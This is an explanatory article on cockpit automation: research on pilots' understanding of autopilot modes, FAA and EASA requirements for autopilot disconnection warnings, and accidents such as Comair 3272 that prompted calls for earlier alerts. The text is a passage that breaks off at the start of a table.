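Just before take-off, the pilots had to say how they would abort at 40 knots. On the 737-300, the autothrottle controls the thrust levers until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. A pilot who pulls the levers back before then must also disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again.

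Sixteen of the 20 left out this step. When the observer asked about it, three realised they had missed it, and two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand. One of the four who got it right thought it was standard procedure and did not know the reason for it. The question was hypothetical, so some pilots might have reacted correctly once they felt the levers move, but most had not considered that the automation would still be controlling the engines.

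#### Leaving approach mode

The pilots also had to explain how they would leave approach mode if air traffic control suddenly told them to turn away once the aircraft was following the landing beam. The three ways to do this were pressing the go-around buttons, switching off the autopilot and both flight directors, and retuning the navigation radio.

Only three pilots could name all of these methods, and seven did not know any. Another seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that would not, such as pressing the approach button again. Sarter and Woods pointed out that a pilot avoiding a collision would have no time for failed attempts.

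#### Losing the glide slope

The simulator lost the glide slope signal at about 3,000 feet on the final approach. The glide slope indicator and the flight director bars disappeared from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. The researchers did not time them, but at a normal descent rate of 800 feet per minute, an aircraft would reach the ground from 3,000 feet in under four minutes.

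Once they knew about the failure, 54% of the pilots could explain its consequences. Since 54% of 20 is not a whole number, apparently not all 20 pilots faced this event. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to announce a problem. The crew of Eastern 401 got the same kind of signal when altitude hold released and its lights went out.

#### What experience changed

Five of the six pilots in training forgot at least once to engage a mode after entering a new target, and were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did this, once each.

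Experienced pilots also matched the mode to the situation. When they had to intercept a radio bearing soon after take-off, 93% chose a mode on the mode control panel, which was quicker than typing a route into the flight management system. At 29,000 feet, with more time, 79% programmed an unexpected descent through the flight management system. Most of the newcomers chose the simpler panel mode for that descent, and all chose it for an earlier climb. These figures, from Sarter and Woods's own study, contradict their statement that newcomers tended always to use the highest level of automation.

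But experience had not removed the gaps in the pilots' understanding. Sarter and Woods thought that some pilots were overconfident, because they had more trouble in the simulator than the survey answers suggested. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can get by for years with a few familiar modes, and may never meet a situation that would expose a mistaken belief about the others.

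### Modes that change without the pilot

In their paper on mode error, part of the same 1993 report, Sarter and Woods argued that the traditional idea of a mode error was too narrow for aircraft. Psychologists had developed it for devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something, so an error meant a wrong action. Because an autopilot can also change mode by itself, a pilot can make an error by failing to act.

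Sarter and Woods used the term "mode awareness" for the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. In their simulator study, pilots had difficulty with this even in a normal take-off. Only five of the 20 pilots expected both main autothrottle indications, one showing that the autothrottle was setting take-off power and the other that a pilot could now move the levers by hand.

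An indirect mode change may have contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore in 1990. A pilot could select open descent by dialling a lower altitude and then pulling the altitude knob. But if the aircraft was already capturing an altitude, dialling a lower one activated open descent without the pull.

Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot at Bangalore did not realise he was within 200 feet of the selected altitude, where the capture began. He dialled a lower altitude, the engines went to idle, and the crew discovered the problem only ten seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods cited a trade magazine's report of the flight data rather than the official investigation.

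Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that automation surprises were most likely when the automation acted without an immediate command, the pilots did not fully understand how it worked, and the displays gave them little information about what it was doing or would do next. They found that crews usually discovered a mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the mode indications. This can leave them little time to recover.

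#### Where the pilots looked

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the annunciator, or may have looked without understanding it. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation by a Boeing human factors specialist, described an experiment that used eye tracking to distinguish between these explanations. Mumaw was concerned that pilots might monitor the automation poorly because the mode control panel is separate from the annunciator. He also noted that pilots had no clear guidance on how to monitor a glass cockpit.

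Researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois recruited ten captains and ten first officers who flew the 747-400 for two US airlines. Each flew a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers changed the runway and the altitude clearances, took the aircraft off its programmed path, and removed the glide slope signal during the approach. They also altered the letters on the annunciator to see whether the pilots noticed. An eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked, and a test after the flight measured their understanding of the automation.

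Sarter, Mumaw and Christopher Wickens reported in 2007 that the pilots looked at basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode indications. The pilots often failed to check the modes they had selected or to notice automatic mode changes. Some read the annunciator but did not work out what the mode meant for the aircraft's behaviour. Putting the panel and the annunciator closer together might help pilots check their selections, but it would not help someone who misunderstood the mode.

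The earlier 737-300 experiment had also suggested that layout mattered. Pilots failed to engage a mode 11 times after entering a target, and ten of these cases involved the lateral or vertical navigation modes. Pilots typed the targets for these modes on a keyboard unit but engaged the modes with buttons on the mode control panel. Sarter and Woods thought the distance between the keyboard and the panel might have contributed, though they did not test another layout.

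Simulator studies pack rare events into an hour, so they cannot show how often pilots meet those events at work. Observers on actual flights can see normal behaviour, but they may wait a long time for something to go wrong. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) lists two studies that documented mode problems by observing actual flights: Wiener's on the Boeing 757 and a 1995 paper by Asaf Degani, Michael Shafto and Alex Kirlik on how crews used modes.

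### Can experienced pilots explain the surprises?

More than two decades after the simulator experiment, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested airline pilots' knowledge on a larger scale in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They gave each of 202 pilots three of five situations in which a properly working system had done something unexpected, and asked them to explain why. They could use 178 of the questionnaires, and the table shows how many pilots gave only acceptable explanations.

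| Situation | Pilots who explained it |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn towards the runway's radio beam, the aircraft flies through it | 83% |
| The crew select a lower altitude as the aircraft begins to level off, and it keeps climbing | 49% |
| The crew select a turn immediately after take-off, and the aircraft flies straight on | 48% |
| The crew enter a new runway, and the aircraft stays on its old heading | 29% |
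| The crew program a descent correctly, but the aircraft misses an altitude restriction | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but those figures appear to be numbers of pilots rather than percentages.

Mauro and colleagues thought the first situation was the easiest because a pilot flying by hand could overshoot the beam for the same reason. The next two depended on rules that have no equivalent in manual flying. For example, an aircraft that has begun to capture an altitude may not respond to a new selection. Pilots could explain the last two only if they knew how the flight management computer stored and used data that the cockpit displays did not show.

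Rank, years of flying, flight hours, experience with automation and the source of a pilot's training did not predict performance. In the 1993 report, pilots with more hours on the 737-300 reported fewer surprises and fewer modes they did not understand, but that report measured what pilots said about themselves rather than how they performed. Pilots may learn to expect or avoid a surprise without learning what causes it. They may also overrate their knowledge, and fewer than 5% of Mauro's pilots said they knew only a small amount about automation.

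Some of the situations in the test may not have applied to the aircraft the pilots were flying, and a pilot who could not write down an explanation might still have handled the event correctly. Still, the results suggest that gaps in understanding persisted beyond the first generation of glass cockpit crews.

### Is training or design at fault?

Manufacturers and researchers have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Woods and Sarter quoted a 1997 paper that blamed "clear misuse of automation" for crashes of aircraft that had nothing wrong with them. Its writer also complained that human factors specialists opposed automation itself. Woods and Sarter rejected the choice between human error and too much automation as explanations. They thought the failures were in the coordination between crews and machines, which depended on both design and training.

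The argument for better training is that pilots often lack knowledge they could learn. Mauro and colleagues argued that automation could not become much simpler because it had to work in a complicated environment. They wanted pilots to learn what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its target is, and what it does when it reaches or misses that target. Mumaw similarly thought that courses taught pilots how to operate the automation but neglected why and when to use each mode.

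Starting with training also made practical sense, because airliners stay in service for decades and a better display takes a long time to reach most crews. Boeing planned to improve training in the short term and displays in the longer term. As a manufacturer, it had an interest in avoiding changes to its existing cockpits, but it was right that training could be improved sooner.

Airlines have limited time for training. One manager told Woods and Sarter, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." The researchers also found that when training improved, economic pressure led airlines to shorten the course rather than teach pilots more.

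Poor displays can also cause the gaps in knowledge that training is supposed to fill. If the cockpit does not show clearly what the automation did, pilots cannot easily learn from a surprise or discover that they misunderstood it. Andre and Degani made a stronger argument, using a car's cruise control as an example. If a device looks the same in two states but behaves differently in each, even a user who understands it perfectly cannot tell from its controls what it will do next.

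These studies cannot show how much mode confusion comes from gaps in pilots' knowledge and how much comes from weak feedback, because none of them compared two displays or two training courses. They show that the two problems occur together, which is consistent with either explanation. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from Boeing aircraft, whose mode names, reversions and display layouts differ from those of Airbus aircraft.

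In 1996 the FAA's Human Factors Team, whose members included Woods and Sarter, reported on the interface between crews and modern flight decks. It found weaknesses in pilots' understanding of the automation and awareness of its modes, and traced them to how the industry designed aircraft, trained crews and regulated both. In 2013 a joint FAA and industry working group on flight path management reported that mode confusion errors were still occurring.

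## How does an autopilot disconnection alarm work?

When an airliner's autopilot disconnects, a light and a sound alert both pilots that one of them must now fly the aircraft. Paragraph (j) of section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness standards, published online in the eCFR as *Flight guidance system*, requires a visual and auditory warning to each pilot that is "timely and distinct from all other cockpit warnings". Paragraph (k) requires a lesser alert, a caution, when the autothrust disconnects.

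Two earlier accidents show why the rule requires both a light and a sound, and a warning to each pilot. The copilot of Pan Am 115 did not see a warning light, and on Eastern 401 the two pilots' annunciators could give different indications.

The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), the proposal that led to the rule, explains the wording. An advisory working group changed "a visual and aural warning" to "a warning (visual and aural)" to make clear that a warning needed both parts. The rule gives no number for "timely" because the right period depends on the situation. The warning must look and sound different from all others so that the crew cannot doubt that they have to take manual control.

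The alarm starts only after the autopilot has disconnected, so for a moment nobody may be controlling the aircraft. The FAA wanted manufacturers to allow for this when they worked out how far a disconnection might upset the aircraft, and to assume that the pilot's hands were off the controls. Recognising an upset would normally take less than a second. In cruise, climb or descent, the pilot would then take at least three seconds to start correcting it. On approach, when pilots should be watching closely, the delay would be one second.

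### Why the autopilot gets a warning and the autothrust a caution

"Warning" and "caution" have set meanings in certification. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a 2001 policy statement, defined a warning as an indication of a hazard that requires immediate corrective action. A caution is for an event that the crew must know about immediately but may not need to act on until later, if at all.

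When the autopilot disconnects, a pilot needs a warning because they have to take the controls at once. The aircraft's behaviour may not make this obvious, as on Pan Am 115, where the spiral began gradually.

Losing the autothrust is usually less urgent. The FAA explained in 2004 that the crew must know about it so that they do not keep expecting the system to hold their chosen speed, but they would not normally have to change the thrust immediately. There could be serious exceptions, such as when an aircraft descending with its engines at idle levels off, because it will lose speed if nobody adds power.

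The current guidance from the FAA extends the same reasoning to aircraft that use several autopilots together.

| Event | Alert | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot disconnects | Warning, with light and sound | Take manual control immediately |
| The autothrust disconnects | Caution | Know that it is no longer controlling thrust, and adjust the levers if necessary |
| One of several autopilots drops out, and the crew may have to act | Caution | Know immediately, and possibly act |
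| One of several autopilots drops out, and the crew need only know | Advisory | Know that the system has lost some capability |

If a design lets pilots engage the autopilot in pitch or roll alone, the FAA wants a separate indication for each axis. Its guidance on the alarm does not address partial disconnection, when the autopilot disconnects in only one axis, as happened in the A310 accident near Novosibirsk.

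The guidance sets no alert level for switching off a flight director, but it does not treat the disappearance of the bars as sufficient notice. The bars can also disappear because the flight director's guidance has become invalid. Sarter and Woods drew a similar conclusion from the lost glide slope in their simulator study.

### From disconnection to silence

The 2001 policy gives the most explicit account of how the alarm should start, continue and stop. The FAA's current guidance adds that re-engaging the autopilot can silence it. The sequence below combines the two.

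| Stage | A pilot presses the quick-disconnect button | The autopilot disconnects by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Autopilot engaged, alarm silent | Autopilot engaged, alarm silent |
| Trigger | The press disconnects the autopilot | A fault or a pilot's override force disconnects it |
| Start | Light and sound begin | Light and sound begin |
| Minimum sounding | The sound completes one cycle, even if the pilot presses again at once | The sound completes one cycle, even if a pilot presses the button at once |
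| Continuation | The sound goes on until a pilot cancels it | The sound goes on until a pilot cancels it |
| Silencing | Another press | One press |
| Re-engagement | Also silences the alarm | Also silences the alarm |

#### Sounding after a deliberate press

The FAA required an alarm even when a pilot disconnects the autopilot with the button, because a pilot has to act immediately whether or not anyone intended the disconnection. The alarm also informs the other pilot and a pilot who pressed the button by accident.

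If an alarm follows every disconnection, the pilot can also infer from silence that the autopilot is still engaged, for example after a push on the column like the Interflug captain's at Moscow. This is a weak signal, however, because the pilot has to notice that an expected sound has not come.

#### The minimum cycle

If the autopilot disconnects by itself just as a pilot presses the disconnect button, the alarm's logic would treat the press as a command to silence the alarm. Without a minimum cycle, the sound could stop almost as soon as it began, and the other pilot might never learn that the autopilot was off. A quick double press would have the same effect.

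#### Continuing until a pilot responds

A busy crew can miss a short sound, as the crew of Eastern 401 apparently missed the altitude chime. An alarm that continues until someone presses a button requires at least one pilot to respond, but pressing the button does not mean that pilot has taken the controls.

#### The additional press

The 2001 policy required a second press to silence the alarm after a pilot disconnected the autopilot with the button. Otherwise, a pilot who disconnected it by accident would silence the alarm with the same press. After an automatic disconnection, one press is enough because nobody has pressed the button.

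#### Re-engagement

Once the pilot re-engages the autopilot, the warning no longer applies and the alarm can stop. But the autopilot may not return to its previous mode. Under the FAA's guidance, an autopilot that engages while the flight director is on should adopt the flight director's mode or a compatible one. If the flight director is off, the autopilot should start in modes that disturb the flight path as little as possible. For example, it might level the wings and hold the current heading.

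Suppose the autopilot disconnects while an aircraft is following a radio beam with its flight directors off. Re-engaging the autopilot could silence the alarm but leave the aircraft holding a heading instead. The silence would correctly indicate that the autopilot was flying, but only the annunciator would show that it was no longer following the beam.

### Garmin's different answer

Some manufacturers treat deliberate and automatic disconnections differently. Garmin's *AFCS Aural Alerts* (2026), part of a manual for the company's automatic flight control system, lists an "autopilot disconnect tone" that sounds once when a pilot disconnects the autopilot and continuously when the autopilot disconnects automatically. A second Garmin manual, dated October 2026, describes the same arrangement.

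With this design, a continuing tone means that the autopilot disconnected itself, which may point to a fault, while a single alert means that someone switched it off. Pilots also avoid an extra button press and a longer noise after every routine disconnection.

The drawback is that an accidental press produces the same single alert as a deliberate one, because the system cannot distinguish the two. A pilot who misses that alert will have to notice the disconnection from the displays or the aircraft's behaviour. Under the 2001 policy, the sound would have continued until someone cancelled it.

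The other alerts in the Garmin list, for overspeed, stall and runaway trim, are spoken, so the tone is easy to tell apart from them. According to a notice above the list, the Split COM function on single-pilot aircraft removes aural alerts from the headsets of the passengers and the co-pilot. On an airliner, this would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to warn each pilot, but § 25.1329 applies to transport category aircraft, which are mostly larger than single-pilot aircraft.

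### The quick-disconnect button

The rule requires an autopilot disconnect button on each control wheel or, on aircraft without wheels, on the equivalent control. A pilot must be able to press it with one hand on the wheel and the other on the thrust levers. The FAA adds that the pilot should not have to change grip or look for the button, and that pressing it should not move the wheel.

Under the same guidance, manufacturers should minimise accidental presses and interference from nearby switches, such as those for the radio and trim. This is in tension with the other requirements, because a pilot who can find the button by thumb without looking can also press it by mistake. The alarm makes this compromise safer because it alerts the pilots to an accidental disconnection.

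Before 2006, US rules also required a "quick release (emergency)" button on each wheel, on the side away from the throttles. The newer rule added autothrust buttons, which must be on the thrust levers. The FAA warned that pilots who changed aircraft types had confused the autothrust button with the go-around button, because the buttons' positions differ between designs.

Manufacturers must also consider what happens if the disconnect button fails. The 2001 policy called for another readily accessible way to disconnect the autopilot unless failure of the button was "extremely improbable", defined as about one failure in a billion flight hours. The FAA now accepts several alternatives, including the engagement switch, a bar on the mode panel and the trim switch on the control wheel, but not pulling a circuit breaker.

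### How the requirement developed

The FAA's 1968 circular on approving autopilots, which stayed in force for 38 years, assumed that at least one pilot would watch the aircraft and the autopilot at all times. The FAA said in 2001 that it had certified autopilots as conveniences that reduced pilots' workload but left them responsible for the flight path. Its tests therefore concentrated on what a failing autopilot would do to the aircraft.

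The agency accepted that pilots could learn of a problem by following their training and procedures, from a dedicated failure indication, or from cues such as a change in attitude or engine noise. A crew watching continuously would presumably notice if the autopilot disconnected.

Accidents and incidents undermined this assumption. In one case, which the NTSB began investigating in 1991, an aircraft was cruising at 31,000 feet when the crew saw failure lights for the navigation system. They checked their instruments and found the aircraft banked steeply to the right. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered. The investigation showed that a failed autopilot could roll an aircraft so slowly that the pilots would not feel it.

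A disconnection alarm would not help with an autopilot that failed in this way but stayed engaged, so the FAA also asked for alerts that come before a disconnection. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which published the final rule, attributed the NTSB's recommendation on slow failures to the Nagoya accident of 1994. But the recommendation's number, A-92-035, dates it to 1992, so the earlier upset more likely prompted it.

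#### The 2001 policy

Until 2006 the US rule on autopilots did not explicitly require a disconnection alarm, while the European rule required one for both automatic and manual disconnections. According to the FAA, American manufacturers provided one anyway because § 25.1309 required them to warn crews of unsafe operating conditions. The alarms on American and European aircraft sounded for slightly different lengths of time, which affected certification.

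The February 2001 policy was meant as a stopgap while a working group of American and European regulators and manufacturers rewrote the rules. The FAA assigned the group this work in 1997 and gave it 18 months, but did not publish a proposed rule until August 2004.

Five commenters responded to a draft of the policy, and one called it "rulemaking by policy". The FAA replied that existing regulations already covered every feature in the draft, and that the policy described one acceptable way to comply. This was legally correct, and certification offices could choose not to apply the policy. Still, a manufacturer that wanted approval without an argument had good reason to follow it.

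Another commenter feared that more alerts would make pilots depend on the automation and watch the aircraft less. The FAA compared the new alerts to ground proximity warnings, which it said had improved safety without replacing the crew's vigilance. The comparison is not conclusive, because a ground proximity warning covers a rare emergency, whereas pilots disconnect the autopilot routinely. But the disconnection alarm gives a crew little reason to relax, because it sounds only when the autopilot has disconnected.

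#### The 2006 rule

The FAA considered the simpler option of adopting whichever of the American and European requirements was stricter. That would have written the disconnection warning into US law with little effort, but the agency rejected it because both sets of rules were out of date. Neither addressed the ways that the modes and transitions of newer, more complex systems could confuse crews.

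The final rule put the alarm in paragraph (j) and modes in paragraph (i). Paragraph (i) requires manufacturers to show pilots the current mode, including armed modes, transitions and reversions, but does not require a sound when the mode changes.

Ten commenters responded to the proposal. None of the comments summarised in the Federal Register challenged the disconnection warning, probably because manufacturers already fitted one. The FAA reworded the paragraph on speed protection but did not change the substance of any paragraph.

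The FAA estimated that the rule would justify its costs if it prevented seven accidents over 34 years. This estimate covers all the changes, including protection against unsafe speeds and against upsets when a pilot overrides the autopilot, and there is no separate figure for the alarm. Paragraph (j) alone may have had little benefit, since most new airliners would have had an alarm without it.

### Europe and the general rule on alerts

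The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) took over Europe's airworthiness standards in 2003. Its proposal for a matching rule, *Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), drew on the same working group. The proposal's paragraph on the alarm differed from the American one only in using "aural" instead of "auditory", and its paragraph on autothrust was identical.

The two regulators also aligned their guidance. EASA's *CRD to NPA 18/2006* (2007), its response to comments on the proposal, records that the FAA asked for changes to the sections on the disconnection alert and its sound, and that EASA accepted them.

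In 2010, the FAA then set general standards for cockpit alerts in § 25.1322, which bear on the disconnection alarm. According to passages reprinted by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), an alert must attract attention through at least two of the senses of hearing, sight and touch. Pilots must be able to acknowledge and suppress it each time it occurs, unless another requirement makes it continuous.

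Paragraph (j), which covers the autopilot, is stricter than the general rule in § 25.1322 because it requires both a visual and an audible warning. A light and a vibrating control would satisfy the general rule but not paragraph (j). The guidance on flight guidance systems treats a sound as optional when the autothrust disconnects, but § 25.1322 requires cautions as well as warnings to alert at least two senses, so a light alone is not enough.

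EASA adopted the same general standards in 2011, with a text fully harmonised with the American one, according to its *CRD to NPA 2009-12*. EASA's current *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* also limits the use of red, amber and yellow on the flight deck for anything other than alerts. A red disconnection light stands out less if red lights are also used for things unrelated to danger.

### How long the sound should last

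The 2001 policy set a minimum duration for the sound but no maximum. Current FAA guidance sets both, though not in seconds. The sound should last long enough for the whole crew to hear and recognise it, but not so long that it distracts them or makes it hard for them to talk.

After an unexpected disconnection, one pilot has to take the controls, and the other may have to read out instruments, identify a fault or talk to air traffic control. A loud alarm interferes with speech and makes all of this harder. The pilots can silence it with a thumb press, but a pilot struggling with an out-of-control aircraft may not have the attention to spare.

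The paragraph on the alarm no longer mentions a minimum cycle or an additional press after a deliberate disconnection, although the FAA said in 2001 that it intended to carry all of the policy's material over into the new circular. The paragraph keeps the broader principle that the crew must hear and recognise the sound, and a list of ways to silence it: the quick-disconnect button, re-engagement, or "another acceptable means". A manufacturer might argue that a timer fits the last category, which would allow a single alert like Garmin's, but the guidance does not specify whether a timer qualifies.

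Equipment can also have built-in limits on how long the alarm sounds. The 2007 European patent application *Method and Device for Audible Warning When an Aircraft Autopilot Is Deactivated* describes an alarm whose first sound has a preset minimum and maximum duration. The minimum would keep a quick press from cutting the sound too short.

### Which aircraft have to comply

The eCFR text, current to 10 June 2026, cites only the April 2006 amendment, so the US requirement has not changed in two decades. The FAA has made minor revisions to the guidance. It updated the references to icing in 2014, and in 2016 it removed an obsolete landing system from the text and replaced the term "pilot-not-flying" with "pilot monitoring".

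The rule applies to new designs and to some changes to old ones. Under the FAA's rule on changed products, a manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft must meet the latest standards only if the change is significant. According to the FAA, replacing an old analogue autopilot with a digital one is not significant by itself, but adding a system that can land the aircraft automatically is. Replacing a whole flight deck of dials with large screens may be significant, in which case the flight guidance system would also have to meet the current rule.

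Even after a significant change, a manufacturer can avoid a requirement by showing that compliance would be impractical. According to the Federal Register, the FAA considers each requirement separately, so an updated aircraft might meet some paragraphs of § 25.1329 and be excused from others. Airliners flying today may therefore have alarms designed to older standards, which sound for different lengths of time and are cancelled in different ways.

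Rowan Companies, the parent of the helicopter operator Era Aviation, asked the FAA to extend the new standards to helicopters and made detailed suggestions about helicopter autopilots. The FAA replied that the rule covered only transport category aeroplanes, and that it might consider the suggestions in future rulemaking.

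## Can the crew be warned before the autopilot disconnects?

The disconnection alarm sounds after the autopilot has stopped flying the aircraft. That can be too late if the aircraft starts to roll or pitch at the same moment. But some disconnections take seconds or minutes to develop, which leaves time to warn the pilots first. In its guidance to manufacturers, the FAA asks for such a warning and calls the idea "bark before bite".

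An autopilot has limited authority, meaning it can push the controls only so hard. Suppose ice on the left wing reduces its lift. The aircraft tends to roll left, so the autopilot turns the control wheel to the right. As the ice gets worse, the autopilot turns the wheel further and the aircraft keeps flying normally. A pilot whose hands are off the wheel doesn't feel this change. If the autopilot then disconnects, nothing opposes the roll, and the pilot takes over an aircraft that is already going out of control.

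Extra fuel in one wing or a weak engine on one side can produce the same effect. In pitch, the usual cause is a failure of the automatic trim, which leaves the autopilot holding the nose in place with the elevators alone.

China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP, lost thrust on one of its four engines and went out of control, and the captain could not stabilise it until it had descended to 9,500 feet. The NTSB blamed his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the flight instruments. It added that he had relied too much on the autopilot after the engine lost thrust.

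### A roll too slow to notice

In the 1991 upset that helped persuade the FAA to ask for earlier warnings, the autopilot apparently caused the roll itself, and it stayed engaged until the crew switched it off. This differs from failures in which the autopilot masks a problem with the aircraft and then disconnects.

The aircraft was an Evergreen International Airlines Boeing 747 carrying cargo from New York to Anchorage on the night of 12 December. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1992), a letter to the FAA, it had rolled past vertical, to about 95 degrees. The crew, alerted only by the navigation failure lights, disconnected the autopilot, levelled the wings and pulled out at about 3 g. Part of the right wing's skin came off and damaged the tail.

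Canadian investigators, assisted by the NTSB, learned of two similar upsets. A British Airways 747 had slowly rolled to 52 degrees in 1989, and an Air Canada 747 had reached 71 degrees in 1990. Both had faulty roll computers. Tests suggested that the Evergreen aircraft's roll computer was also faulty. The computer's manufacturer had already received it for repair three times, twice because of uncommanded rolls.

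The NTSB objected that a slow roll might go unnoticed for longer than the three seconds the FAA's tests allowed, especially at night or on a long cruise. It asked the FAA to require visual and aural warnings of excessive bank on all 747s. The Seattle Times' *Autopilots Blamed In Sudden 747 Rolls* (1992) quoted a Boeing spokesman as saying, "We believe the autopilot system is safe."

The FAA declined to order the warnings in April 1997. It said that autopilot-related rolls on the 747 were rarer than its design goal of one in 100,000 flight hours, and that new 747s already had a spoken bank angle warning. Three months earlier, an autopilot on a much smaller airliner had disconnected in a steep bank, with no warning beforehand.

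### Comair 3272

On 9 January 1997, Comair flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop with 29 people on board, was approaching Detroit in cloud. The autopilot was flying it level at 4,000 feet but could not control engine power, so the pilots had to maintain the speed themselves. The controller had asked them to slow to 150 knots, and they had not extended the flaps. The NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) reconstructs what happened when the controller then told them to turn left.

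| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:54:05 | The aircraft begins a left turn on autopilot |
| 15:54:10 | The bank reaches 23 degrees; the autopilot starts moving the wheel back to the right, but the bank keeps steepening |
| 15:54:14 | The speed falls below 150 knots |
| 15:54:16 | The bank passes 30 degrees, and engine power begins to increase |
| 15:54:21 | The captain says, "Looks like your low speed indicator" |
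| 15:54:24 | At 146 knots and beyond 45 degrees of bank, the autopilot disconnects and its alarm sounds |
| 15:54:26 | The aircraft is banked about 140 degrees, with its nose 17 degrees down |
| 15:54:29 | The "bank angle" warning sounds |
| 15:54:40 | The recording ends |

The disconnection alarm worked as designed, but the first officer was saying "thanks" as it sounded, apparently for the captain's remark about the speed. Less than two seconds later, the aircraft was most of the way onto its back, and nobody survived the crash.

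Embraer, the manufacturer, calculated that the autopilot had been applying about 43 pounds of force to the wheel just before it disconnected, the limit of its authority. The EMB-120's ailerons had no hydraulic power, so the airflow could push them when nothing held them. After the disconnection, the wheel swung from about 18 degrees right to 19 degrees left, which added to the roll the autopilot had been resisting.

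#### What the pilots could notice

The ice was a thin, rough layer that the pilots may not have been able to see. They had not turned on the de-icing boots, the rubber strips on the wings that inflate to crack ice. Comair's procedure was to wait until the ice was thick enough to measure by eye. The NTSB's *Comair Findings* adds that the descent, turns and speed changes on autopilot might have hidden the aircraft's gradual loss of performance. If the pilots had been flying by hand, they would probably have felt the extra force needed on the wheel.

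The pilots did have some clues. The captain noticed the low speed. When investigators repeated the flight in a simulator, they saw the left grip of the control wheel rise in the last three or four seconds before the autopilot disconnected, sometimes blocking the view of the bottom of the instrument panel. The stall warning was no help because its designers had set it for a wing without ice, and it sounded at about the moment of disconnection. The NTSB also criticised the pilots for accepting 150 knots in icing conditions without extending the flaps, though it named the FAA's inadequate icing standards and oversight as the probable cause.

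#### The missing warning

In the mode it was using, the autopilot could command a bank of at most 27.5 degrees, and it disconnected at 45 degrees. Between those angles, the aircraft was banked more steeply than the autopilot could have commanded, but no system alerted the crew.

AlliedSignal, which made the ground proximity warning system, originally set its bank angle warning to sound at 40 degrees. The FAA made the company raise the threshold to 50 because it feared too many nuisance warnings when pilots practised steep turns. AlliedSignal told investigators that the warning could easily use a threshold of 30 or 35 degrees with the autopilot on and 50 with it off. This would have avoided most of the nuisance warnings the FAA feared, since the lower threshold would not have applied to pilots practising steep turns by hand.

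A warning at 30 degrees of bank would have given the Comair crew about eight seconds before the disconnection. The NTSB concluded that with such a warning they "might have been able to avoid" the upset. Its caution was reasonable. In simulations with the autopilot on, adding power equally to both engines prevented the upset at 150 knots but not at 145, and the accident aircraft was between those speeds when it passed 30 degrees. The crew could also have disconnected the autopilot themselves and reduced the bank, with their hands already on the wheel.

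### Flying by hand in ice

American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR 72 turboprop, crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994 after an uncommanded roll, killing all 68 people on board. The NTSB's investigation covered the rules for certifying aircraft in ice and pilot training for unusual attitudes. The measures that followed relied on better ice protection and on what pilots could see, rather than on a new autopilot alert.

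Operators fitted ATR 42s and 72s with larger de-icing boots, which covered nearly twice as much of the upper surface of the outer wings. The FAA published visual signs to help pilots recognise icing from unusually large water droplets, and required pilots who found such icing to turn off the autopilot and leave the area quickly.

These measures depended on pilots recognising the ice. In 1996, the FAA ordered flight manuals for other turboprops, including the EMB-120, to describe the signs of large-droplet icing and how to escape it. This did not prevent the crash of Comair 3272, whose crew probably did not notice any significant ice.

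After the Comair accident, the NTSB concluded that pilots needed to turn off the autopilot whenever they flew in icing conditions. This rule was more practical than one based on seeing ice on the wings, because Comair's manual defined icing conditions by temperature and visible moisture. But it would mean long periods of hand flying in winter cloud, when pilots most need their workload reduced. A reliable warning would let them keep the autopilot on and still have some sense of how much it was correcting.

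### The dispute over an earlier alert

The FAA proposed a general alert of this kind in September 1999, in the draft of its policy on autopilot awareness. The FAA wanted a sound and a visual caution before conditions led to "an automatic disconnect, unsafe attitude, or stall warning". It suggested that manufacturers monitor several things, including:

- how close the autopilot was to the limit of its authority
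- whether the aircraft was out of trim, or the trim was moving too fast
- whether the speed, bank or pitch was outside the range meant for autopilot flight

Several commenters objected that warning the crew first would require the autopilot to stay engaged for a time after its monitors had found a failure. Many faults require immediate disconnection, and any delay would let a faulty autopilot keep moving the controls. The commenters also pointed out that some of the listed conditions could occur in normal flight, so a useful alert would be hard to design without frequent nuisance alarms.

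The first objection was sound, because the draft appeared to require a warning before any automatic disconnection caused by the listed conditions. The FAA changed this in its final policy of February 2001, although it described the change as a clarification. A fault in the autopilot's computer or one of its motors could now cause an immediate disconnection without an earlier alert. The alert was only for conditions that lasted or built up over time, or that would not cause a disconnection by themselves. The FAA's example was an autopilot that stayed close to its maximum roll authority for a specific period.

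Whether the autopilot should stay on while the crew prepare to take over depends mostly on what has gone wrong. If ice or unequal thrust is pulling the aircraft to one side, a working autopilot is helping, and there is a case for keeping it on during the warning. If the autopilot itself has failed, keeping it on can make things worse.

The second objection was harder to answer. The FAA agreed that manufacturers had to design the alert carefully, but it did not say how long "a specific period" should be. A longer period filters out brief corrections for gusts but leaves less time for a warning. On Comair 3272, the autopilot started moving the wheel back to the right 14 seconds before it disconnected. A monitor that waited ten seconds before alerting the crew would have given them at most four seconds of warning.

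### "Bark before bite"

The FAA's current guidance keeps the narrower version and describes three situations that manufacturers should consider.

| What the system detects | What it may indicate | What the pilots risk |
|---|---|---|
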